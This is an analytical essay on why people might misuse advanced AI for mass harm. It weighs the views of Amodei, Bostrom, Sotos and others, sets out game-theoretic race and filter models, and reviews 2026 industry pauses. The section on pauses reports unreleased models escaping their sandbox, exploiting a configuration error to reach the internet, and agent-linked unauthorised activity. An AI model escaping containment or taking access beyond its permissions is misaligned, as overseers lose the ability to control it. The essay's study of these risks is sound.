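- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must end in order to be saved.
- Some future ecoterrorists might think the biosphere can survive only without humans.
- Some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality consists in reducing suffering, might conclude that it would be best if nobody were left to suffer.
- "Idiosyncratic" killers, such as school shooters, want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

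Torres also includes a superintelligent machine, which is not a matter of human incentives. Several of these types, such as the negative utilitarian, are dangerous only once doomsday weapons are widely available, so a history of terrorism would tell us little about them.

The answer also depends on how much destruction someone has in mind. *Who would destroy the world?* is about the end of humanity or of its prospects. Amodei fears an attack that kills millions, and Bostrom's threshold is 15 per cent of the world's population. A later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four possible aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Torres observes that Kaczynski wanted civilization to collapse but did not want humans to die out. A nationalist group might likewise not want extinction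 but still be willing to kill a million of its enemies. The risk of an epidemic reaching its own people should restrain such a group, but Amodei worries that advances in biology could weaken this restraint by making more selective attacks possible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is a well-known sceptic of this argument, and bet the astronomer Martin Rees that a biological disaster would not happen. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that very few people have both the skill and the wish to cause mass destruction, and that powerful technologies take many cooperating people, which gives society more chances to intervene. This is persuasive about the past, but the argument from AI is that the skill will stop being rare. A system that could do the work of a team would also remove the colleagues who might have gone to the police. Pinker's case therefore depends on the claim that AI cannot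 replace the skill and the team.

### Whether the number stays the same

The residual may also change with politics. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating it as a fixed list of people. He says it is better to ask which experiences turn a person into a member, and he thinks living under totalitarianism is an important one. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a gifted astrophysics student in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade.

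Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of the residual. Some people embrace the regime's contempt for life, and others become so disillusioned that they lose their empathy. If so, policies against totalitarianism would shrink the residual. He adds that surveillance on the scale Bostrom considers as a remedy might instead enlarge the residual by creating the conditions that radicalize people.

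A novel can show how such a change might happen in one mind, but not how often it happens. Ćirković also draws on scholars of totalitarianism such as Hannah Arendt, but he has no measurements of how many people turn to apocalyptic violence under different governments. His claim that this number can change is easier to accept. Amodei describes a similar variation in how people kill. In the 1970s and 1980s, serial killers were common and copied more famous ones. In the 1990s and 2000s, they became less common and mass shootings became more common. He knows of no technology that caused the change, and thinks violent people were copying whatever was popular.

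If fashion decides which method murderers choose, the premise that some of them will choose a biological weapon doesn't follow from human nature. But a long period in which nobody chooses one is not very reassuring, because fashions can change quickly and one notorious attack might start a new fashion.

### What limited past attackers

Amodei thinks the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale may be negatively correlated, but he names exceptions. Kaczynski is one, and two others are closer to the danger Amodei has in mind.

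The cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more. Sarin doesn't spread from person to person, so the attack harmed only the people who were exposed to it. Seiichi Endo, a member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola as weapons. Amodei, who mistakenly calls Endo the cult's leader, writes that even he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. The cult had the motive, money and organization, and it spent years trying, but its biological programme failed because it lacked the ability.

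The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Amodei names Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, as the person who seems to have sent them, but Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, so no court has tested the case against him. Whoever sent the letters had overcome the obstacle that defeated Aum. The attack was still small, partly because anthrax, like sarin, is not contagious, and partly because of how the sender used it. The letters went to a handful of addresses and announced the danger, and some told the reader to take penicillin, which would be odd if the sender wanted to kill as many people as possible.

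Amodei says these attackers didn't use a contagious agent because they couldn't make or obtain one. This explanation fits Aum well, but the letter sender's aims seem to have mattered at least as much as any lack of skill. Together, the cases suggest that lack of ability has been a barrier, but also that a capable and murderous person may stop far short of mass destruction.

Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the negative correlation. He answers that only capable people succeed at difficult attacks, so the successful attackers we know about will look capable even if most people who want to kill are not. School shootings, which take little ability, attract a different sort of person. He predicts that many less able people would attempt mass killing if AI removed the need for skill.

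The explanation is coherent, but it implies that the people he worries about are hard to observe. By definition, they have not yet carried out a sophisticated attack, so the record of sophisticated attacks includes almost none of them. School shootings are evidence that such people exist, but not that they would choose a slow, technical method.

### How much ability AI would spread

For the argument to work, AI has to do more than teach facts. Sotos (2017) notes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, but counts only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, who could end civilization with nuclear weapons. An attacker must make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Biological agents would make delivery easier because they spread by themselves, but they would not remove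 the problem.

Amodei accepts that information alone is not enough. He fears a system that guides an average person through a long process over weeks or months and helps when something goes wrong, the way technical support helps a customer who knows nothing about computers. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in another science or in engineering through the whole process.

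Amodei's evidence so far supports a smaller effect. The larger of the two figures from Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements was a threefold improvement. In the invented example, that would raise the share of attackers who succeed from 10 to 30 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe from 7.7 to 21 per cent. This is a large increase, but much smaller than the jump to 98 per cent, which came from making fifty times as many people capable of an attack. Amodei expects AI to enable thousands of people who could not have started without it, rather than only improve the odds of those who could nearly have managed alone. He bases this on how fast AI has been improving.

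An AI system that helped a novice kill thousands would be terrible, but it would not be a Type-1 vulnerability on Bostrom's scale unless it put civilization at risk. That would require a great many people to use it that way, or each attack to do much more harm.

### Whether they would try

Amodei says the best objection to his view, and one he has rarely seen raised, is that murderers may not use a model even if it could in principle help them. Most individual killers are disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict, and biological weapons may not appeal to them. These weapons are reasonably likely to infect the attacker, don't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and are hard to aim at particular victims. The work would also take months even with expert guidance, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience.

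These obstacles come from the attackers' own wishes and habits. AI could reduce the patience an attack requires, but it would not obviously make a slow, indiscriminate method attractive to someone who wants a gunfight. If the objection is right, the share of people who choose this method could stay tiny even if the share able to use it rises sharply, which is the case shown in the left-hand column of the table.

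Amodei calls this very flimsy protection. A disturbed person's motives can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used chatbots, though not for biological attacks. He also points to ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who were willing to prepare for a long time. Anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose a biological weapon. He writes that even if that motive is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once".

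The last point is true and is a reason to take even a small probability seriously, but it does not show that the probability is large. In the first version of the invented example, one success would be enough for disaster, yet there is a 92 per cent chance that none occurs.

The reply about ideological terrorists is more convincing, but it changes the argument. The hijackers were organized and patient, unlike the unstable, undisciplined loner. They are more like Aum, which worked on biological weapons for years and failed because it didn't know enough. AI might supply the knowledge that a group like that lacks. The argument is therefore stronger for determined organizations than for the large population of angry individuals. But there are few such organizations, so the law of large numbers is less help in predicting what they will do. They also have more members who can make mistakes or inform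 on the others.

### Whether anyone would stop them

Police and intelligence agencies already stop some attacks, but the argument holds if they miss even one. Aum killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before the subway attack, and the police did not break up the cult in time. Amodei notes that Kaczynski avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and suggests that what makes capable attackers dangerous also makes them hard to catch. It's less clear that this applies to the people he thinks AI would newly empower. Someone who needs AI to guide him through a laboratory procedure may also be careless about hiding it, and months of preparation would give other people time to notice.

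Companies that make genetic material to order are another obstacle, but currently an unreliable one. Amodei reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, the United States had no federal requirement that providers screen orders. This supports the premise that attackers could get through, though a law requiring screening could make it harder.

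If an attack starts an epidemic, defence becomes much harder. The infection spreads without further help from the attacker, while people have to detect and identify the disease, develop a treatment, and manufacture and deliver perhaps billions of doses. Sotos and Amodei both expect defence to lag for this reason, although Amodei thinks future technology could shift the balance. Sotos adds that a cure is useless if leaders decide too late to deploy it.

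In Bostrom's most severe scenarios, one release can kill billions, so stopping nine groups out of ten would not be enough, because the tenth could still kill that many. Stopping nine out of ten would save most of the victims if the technology were less destructive.

### Would a smaller residual help?

Bostrom thinks the danger would fall surprisingly little if fewer people wanted to cause it, perhaps because of better mental health care or the policies against totalitarianism that Ćirković recommends. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly reduce Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half.

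Bostrom's reasoning depends on how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, which nobody knows. If a new technology lets an average person kill a million people, he says, it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation, at 15 per cent of eight billion people, or 1.2 billion deaths, would then take about 1,200 attackers, 120, 12, two or one. He therefore suggests a prior (a set of probabilities assigned before any evidence comes in) that is fairly uniform in log space. This means each tenfold range is about equally likely to contain the true number, so 1 to 10 is about as likely as 100 to 1,000.

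Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number required lies between the new number and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is about 0.3 of a tenfold step. Suppose the number required could be as low as one. A thousand attackers is three tenfold steps above one, so halving them removes 0.3 out of 3, or 10 per cent of the risk. A million is six steps above one, so the reduction is 5 per cent. Bostrom's range therefore follows from his prior if there would be between a thousand and a million successful attackers.

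Shrinking the residual helps much more when very few successes are expected. In the first version of the invented example, where the expected number of successes is 0.08 and one is enough, halving the residual nearly halves the risk, from 7.7 to 3.9 per cent. Where the expected number is 4, it lowers the risk from 98 to 86 per cent, which is not far from Bostrom's range. His claim is about a technology that has already made mass killing easy for ordinary people. Before that stage, a smaller residual would help a great deal. Bostrom allows something similar for the first few years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists can use it and closer screening of laboratory staff could make a real difference.

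The same calculation applies to any other factor in the chain. A safeguard that stops half of all attackers reduces the number of successes as much as halving the residual does. So if Bostrom is right about the mature technology, moderately effective safeguards would also do little good by then, and it would be much better to have them before the ability spreads.

### A model with two numbers

Sotos, a physician, reaches an even gloomier conclusion with a simple model. He wanted to estimate how long technological civilizations last, in order to explain why astronomers have found no others. His model needs only the number of people or groups who could end civilization, E, and the probability P that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and the first attempt always works, the chance that civilization survives for y years is

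(1 − P)^(E × y)

If E people are able to end civilization and each has a probability P of doing so in a given year, the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years, meaning civilization has an even chance of ending by then. With 10,000 such people and a one in ten million chance for each, the median is about 700 years, and there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster within the first ten.

P covers folly, incompetence and accident as well as malice, and the first three could be enough without malice. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99 per cent, even though none of them wants to hurt anybody.

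Sotos assumes that E and P stay constant, though he admits this is unlikely in a real civilization. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. Better defences would lower E, because an attack that others can reliably defeat doesn't count as a means of ending civilization. He doubts that defences would keep E at zero for long, since a succession of different attacks could each need a different remedy. The assumption of independence is also doubtful if violent people imitate each other, as Amodei believes.

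To roughly estimate E, Sotos searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He treats these authors as people who might one day have the ability, but says that far fewer engineer organisms. If an AI system replaced their training, even more people could gain the ability.

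He has no comparable source for P. If P is one in ten million a year for each of 180,000 able people, the median survival time is about 39 years. The invented example implies a much smaller P. In it, one person in a million wants destruction, one in a hundred of those chooses the method, and one in ten of those succeeds. The combined chance is one in a billion, or one in ten billion a year if the example covers a decade. At that yearly chance, with the same 180,000 people, the median survival time is about 39,000 years.

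## The argument from competition and profit

Sotos's P, the chance that someone able to end civilization does so in a given year, is small because so few people want that outcome. A second argument for expecting destructive misuse rests on more common motives. Most governments, companies and criminals want money, safety or an advantage over rivals. If their situation rewards dangerous acts, many of them will commit those acts. This danger would remain even if nobody wanted to end civilization.

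### Ordinary motives and Type-2 vulnerabilities

Bostrom calls a vulnerability Type-2 when destruction gets no easier but people have stronger reasons to do things that lead to it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. His main example is a "safe first strike". In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating, as in "worse global warming".

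The incentive in a Type-2b case can be very weak. Bostrom imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income. If half the world's population takes it, civilization collapses. He finds it plausible that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people. Making people more altruistic would not help much. If it raised the saving needed to tempt half of humanity from 1 per cent to 2, it would prevent disaster only where the actual saving lay between those two figures.

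A tax larger than the saving would remove the temptation without changing anyone's character. Bostrom worries that too few states would agree to such a tax, even if each could enforce it perfectly at home.

Type-2a cases involve far fewer actors, sometimes only two superpowers. Bostrom writes that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Such goodwill would be hard to bring about, but easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

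### Governments that fear each other

By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, or the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines mattered most, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Earlier American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines a history in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect, so neither side could count on retaliating.

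Some invented figures show how fear could then start a war. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival struck first, but only 10 if it struck first itself. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p, so attacking becomes the better choice once p passes 10 per cent. The rival makes the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, and p can climb past 10 per cent even though neither wants a war. If both sides had secure submarines, a government with the same leaders would also lose about 100 by striking first, and nothing short of a certain enemy attack would justify it.

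Amodei describes an advantage in AI that could frighten governments in a similar way. He thinks that if one country's military owned his "country of geniuses" and no other state had anything comparable, the others would be as helpless as mice at war with humans. A government that expected to fall that far behind would have a motive to speed up its own programme, steal its rival's models or attack before the gap opened. Fear of this kind already affects what developers are willing to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

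Fear can also lead governments to prepare weapons they have publicly renounced. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating may want a secret programme of its own as insurance, and the treaty has no inspectors to check whether the suspicion is right. AI might make such a programme easier to hide by reducing the number of specialists it needs.

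A government that owns a weapon won't necessarily use it, especially if it might infect the government's own population. Amodei, who is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. A government could therefore have good reasons both to keep a secret laboratory and to help stop terrorists from building one.

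### Why crime pays and mass killing usually doesn't

A criminal who wants money has reason to attempt a crime if the expected takings exceed its cost plus the expected punishment. Suppose a fraudster spends $5 worth of time tailoring each message to its victim, one message in a thousand brings in $2,000, and the expected punishment is equivalent to 50 cents a message. Each message brings in $2 on average but costs him $5.50, so he gives up. If an AI system cuts the cost of tailoring a message to 10 cents, he makes an average of $1.40 on each one, which gives him an incentive to send as many as he can, even though neither his wishes nor the law has changed.

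Mass killing is seldom profitable, because dead victims can't pay. Amodei also says that people skilled enough to release a plague tend to have a lot to lose. An extortionist who threatens a whole city can get money for his threat only until he carries it out, and the government has good reason to refuse and to hunt him down, because paying him invites the next demand. Theft and ordinary blackmail bring in money at much lower risk.

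Profit can still lead to destruction indirectly. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom may kill patients it had no wish to harm. Criminals also sell to one another, and someone who sells hacking tools, or access to an AI model without safeguards, may supply a buyer who wants destruction and could never have made the product himself. The profit motive is therefore a good reason to expect a lot of limited harm, but it makes catastrophe more likely mainly when sellers supply people who have other motives.

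### Why a decent developer might release a dangerous model

How much help any of these people get from AI depends largely on what developers release. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Grace, explains why someone who cares about humanity's survival might release a system that threatens it. A person might have to choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call off the project. They think there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one, and calling off the project would badly damage their career. If it would end their career, stopping would seem worthwhile only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as that career. If they also expect another company to deploy a similar model, stopping achieves even less.

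Customers can add to the pressure. In another example, someone who fears that AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity still hires an AI lawyer for $100, because a human one costs $10,000 and a single purchase makes little difference. People who choose the cheapest AI model, or the one that refuses the fewest requests, would each do almost no harm, but together they would put careful companies at a disadvantage. This is the Type-2b pattern, and it strengthens the incentives of a few powerful developers.

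AI Impacts was writing about AI systems with harmful aims of their own, and part of its argument is that the disaster may come decades after the decision. Misuse could follow within months of a release, while the company still exists to take the blame and still employs the person who approved the release. That should make developers somewhat more careful about misuse than the argument implies, at least where investigators can trace the harm to a particular model.

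### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much safety rival developers would give up. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

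A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

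s = µ / (e × n)

and the teams choose complete safety if µ is at least e × n. With e and µ both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable one always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Its level of precaution equals its lead in capability divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner takes a fifth of the possible precautions and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

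| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know more about where they stand, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind.

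However, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, build trust or share discoveries, and that researchers could favour approaches in which cutting corners saves little time. But merging also concentrates power, a drawback their model leaves out. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, defends competition partly because it helps prevent such concentration.

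No one has measured µ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, that precautions never help a team to win, and that no government intervenes. Readers questioned the last two assumptions in an online discussion called *AI arms race*. One argued that a system has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world, and proposed adding a regulator to the model. Real AI companies can also share a market for years, which should make them less tempted to risk everything to finish first.

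The model may be too optimistic about misuse, though, because in it a disaster is as bad for the winner as for anyone else. A terrorist attack planned with the help of a company's product might kill thousands of strangers but do the company almost no harm.

### A game about misuse filters

Amodei worries about a similar temptation in the market for finished models. In some of Anthropic's models, the filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running the model for users (inference costs). When he wrote in January 2026, only some other companies had such filters, and nothing required any company to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its filter even though all would be better off if everyone kept theirs.

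This example uses invented payoffs for two firms, A and B. A filter costs its owner 5. Removing it causes expected harm of 20: 2 to the firm that removed it, 4 to the other firm (for instance, through lost public trust in AI products) and 14 to the public. The first figure in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B keeps its filter | B removes its filter |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its filter | −5, −5 | −9, −2 |
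| A removes its filter | −2, −9 | −6, −6 |

A loses less by removing its filter, whatever B does. It loses 2 instead of 5 if B keeps its own filter, and 6 instead of 9 if B removes it. B faces the same choice, so both remove their filters. Each then loses 6 and the public loses 28. If both had kept their filters, each would have lost 5.

This is a prisoner's dilemma only because of the harm to the other firm. Without that harm, each firm would lose only 2 when both filters were gone, so both would be content and only the public would suffer. Amodei also calls the problem a negative externality, meaning a harm to outsiders, which describes both versions. The difference matters politically because firms in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds them all, while firms that gain while only the public suffers have a reason to lobby against it.

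If a liability law raised a firm's own share of the harm it causes from 2 to 6, removing the filter would still save 5 but would now cost 6, so each firm would keep its filter whatever the other did. Any share above 5 would have this effect. If courts made a firm pay for all 18 units of harm to others, but only when someone could trace the harm to its model, the chance of tracing it would have to exceed one in six for the firm to keep its filter.

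Liability is weaker against the worst disasters, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns and the damages from an attack that killed millions would exceed that. A law could instead require the filter. Engineers might also bring its cost below 2, or customers might pay extra for a safer product.

In the game, each filter prevents a fixed amount of harm. In practice, a terrorist whom A's model refuses can try B's. If B has already removed its filter, A's filter prevents less harm, and A has even less reason to pay for it. An equally capable open-weight model would make both filters less effective, since anyone could download it and run it without a filter.

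If firms prefer a higher payoff, they will choose removal or caution depending on the rules, so predictable incentives don't make the outcome inevitable. The pessimist can still reply that legislators also have incentives and may not pass the law, particularly if they fear that companies that dislike it will move to other countries.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy on which safeguards its models need, and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate ones. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relays a report by Axios, Anthropic would still delay dangerous AI "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts: when teams know one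 another's capabilities, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. People who favour looser commitments say that AI changes quickly and that a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that no longer improve safety.

OpenAI nevertheless went on to pause training voluntarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

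During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as thezvi noted in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*.

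Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier and could expect investors to be watching closely.

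Someone who thinks competition will defeat caution can point out that these pauses changed little. They lasted days or weeks, and both of OpenAI's came after embarrassing failures. Anthropic gave up its firmest promise because a rival might catch up. One contributor to the online discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* doubted that anyone would feel safer if the company had stopped six months earlier, and thought it could do more good by gaining market share and influence.

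Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company must stay near the front for its example to influence others, and that this also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI sooner. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

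People who think the outcome depends on choices can reply that the companies paused even though it hurt them. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause really set it back against competitors. Amodei calls Anthropic's delays costly. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't always determine what companies do, even over weeks when rivals could have gained ground.

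In terms of the filter game, OpenAI may have stopped because its share of the expected harm had risen. Its agents had broken out of its test environments, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorised activity linked to the agents, so it could hardly avoid the blame. A developer may never face that pressure if its model helps a stranger plan an attack without anyone noticing. OpenAI's pauses are also weak evidence about how long companies will pay for misuse filters, because the pauses dealt with agents that got out of control. Anthropic's delay is more relevant, because it is partly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft, and a thief could run a stolen model without the filters.

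Both companies now want rules that would apply to their rivals. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. Firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for such rules, but so might a leading company that wants to slow down its competitors.

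OpenAI and Amodei disagree about who should enforce the rules. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves but does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could test models and block their training or release. In the filter game, a promise that nobody can check doesn't change the payoffs, because a firm can remove its filter and claim to have kept it.

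OpenAI has also promised to publish regular figures on how well its models predict text, which it regards as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Those figures would help other companies judge how close the race is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge tends to make teams less careful. A company deciding whether it can be cautious without falling too far behind also needs to know which safeguards its rivals use, and the figures would not include that information.

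## The argument that institutions and defaults decide the outcome

When OpenAI asks for shared standards and Amodei asks for a testing law, both assume rules can change what competitors do. Some writers go further and think rules and defaults matter more than motives.

The argument starts from the observation that every large population includes people who are greedy, frightened or full of hatred, and that this changes only slowly. Yet the amount of serious harm people do varies widely across countries and decades. If motives hardly differ, they can't explain most of that variation, so other things must, such as laws, customs, product design or the supply of a dangerous material. People can choose many of these, so they can also choose, within limits, how much destructive misuse of AI there will be.

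The last step is the easiest to attack. Harm may vary because of luck, or because of a discovery made for reasons unrelated to safety. People may also be unable to stick to a safer choice if competitors gain by abandoning it. The first observation can also be questioned, since Ćirković thinks tyranny increases the number of people who want destruction. But if he is right, political institutions affect motives as well as opportunities, and so matter more.

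### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's theories. In 2015 Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the essay on structural risk, argued that the term covers a family of claims, some worth defending. The claims differ on how independently technology develops and how strongly it shapes society. The rival view, constructivism, is that social groups decide what a technology becomes.

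Dafoe thinks both views can be right at different scales. A historian who studies one laboratory over ten years will see people arguing and making choices. Over centuries and across many states, a pattern may appear that nobody chose. Dafoe suggests that military and economic competition produces this pattern, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. For example, a state that refuses rifles risks conquest by one that buys them, so eventually every surviving state has rifles, even though each government debated the matter freely.

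His theory is a serious problem for the claim that humanity can simply choose not to build powerful AI, but less of a problem for efforts to prevent misuse. A state gains an advantage over its rivals by having AI, but not by letting its citizens use AI to make a plague. If anything, competition should favour states that can use the technology while keeping it away from terrorists. The theory predicts misuse only where a precaution puts a competitor at a net disadvantage, as with the filters that add to the cost of running a model, or where the state itself misuses AI.

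Nuclear energy shows that the same physics can lead to very different outcomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power stations. People living near a power station bear the risk of an accident, and in many countries their opposition held the industry back.

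### Why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, though some leaders came close. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), an article on this restraint, the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a four-phase plan whose last phase was general nuclear war. These governments had the weapons and a reason to use them, so motive and ability alone don't explain the outcome.

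The usual explanation for why leaders don't use nuclear weapons is deterrence, meaning that they hold back because the enemy could retaliate. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this account "either wrong or incomplete" in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). In a later book with the same title, Tannenwald notes that fear of retaliation can't explain why Britain didn't use nuclear weapons in the Falklands War of 1982, since Argentina had none.

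Tannenwald's own explanation is that governments came to follow a taboo, treating nuclear weapons as a separate category that a decent state doesn't use, even when using them might help. The Falklands War is clearer evidence that fear of an Argentine bomb didn't restrain Britain than that a taboo did, because Britain won with conventional weapons and would have outraged its allies by using nuclear ones. If there is a taboo, people had to build it, and *Stigmatizing the Bomb* traces its growth partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons.

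Governments also changed who could fire nuclear weapons. *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that American commanders in the early years might have been able to use them without a presidential order. Eisenhower and other presidents also authorized commanders to use them in an emergency if they could not reach the president. Later safeguards reversed the default, so that a weapon would stay unused unless someone at the top released it.

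Neither deterrence nor a taboo would have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted nuclear weapons and cared little about either. The scarcity of bomb material did more to stop such groups. Controlling the supply took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They think this was feasible only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around.

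The biological weapons treaty had no comparable bottleneck. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons, expected to hide them, and secretly broke the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments that suspected the truth had no right to inspect the site. Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992.

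### How much of this was luck

Tannenwald accepts that luck played some part in the non-use of nuclear weapons. A sceptic can go further and argue that we would not be here to discuss the question if a nuclear war had wiped us out, so our survival proves little about whether institutions prevented one.

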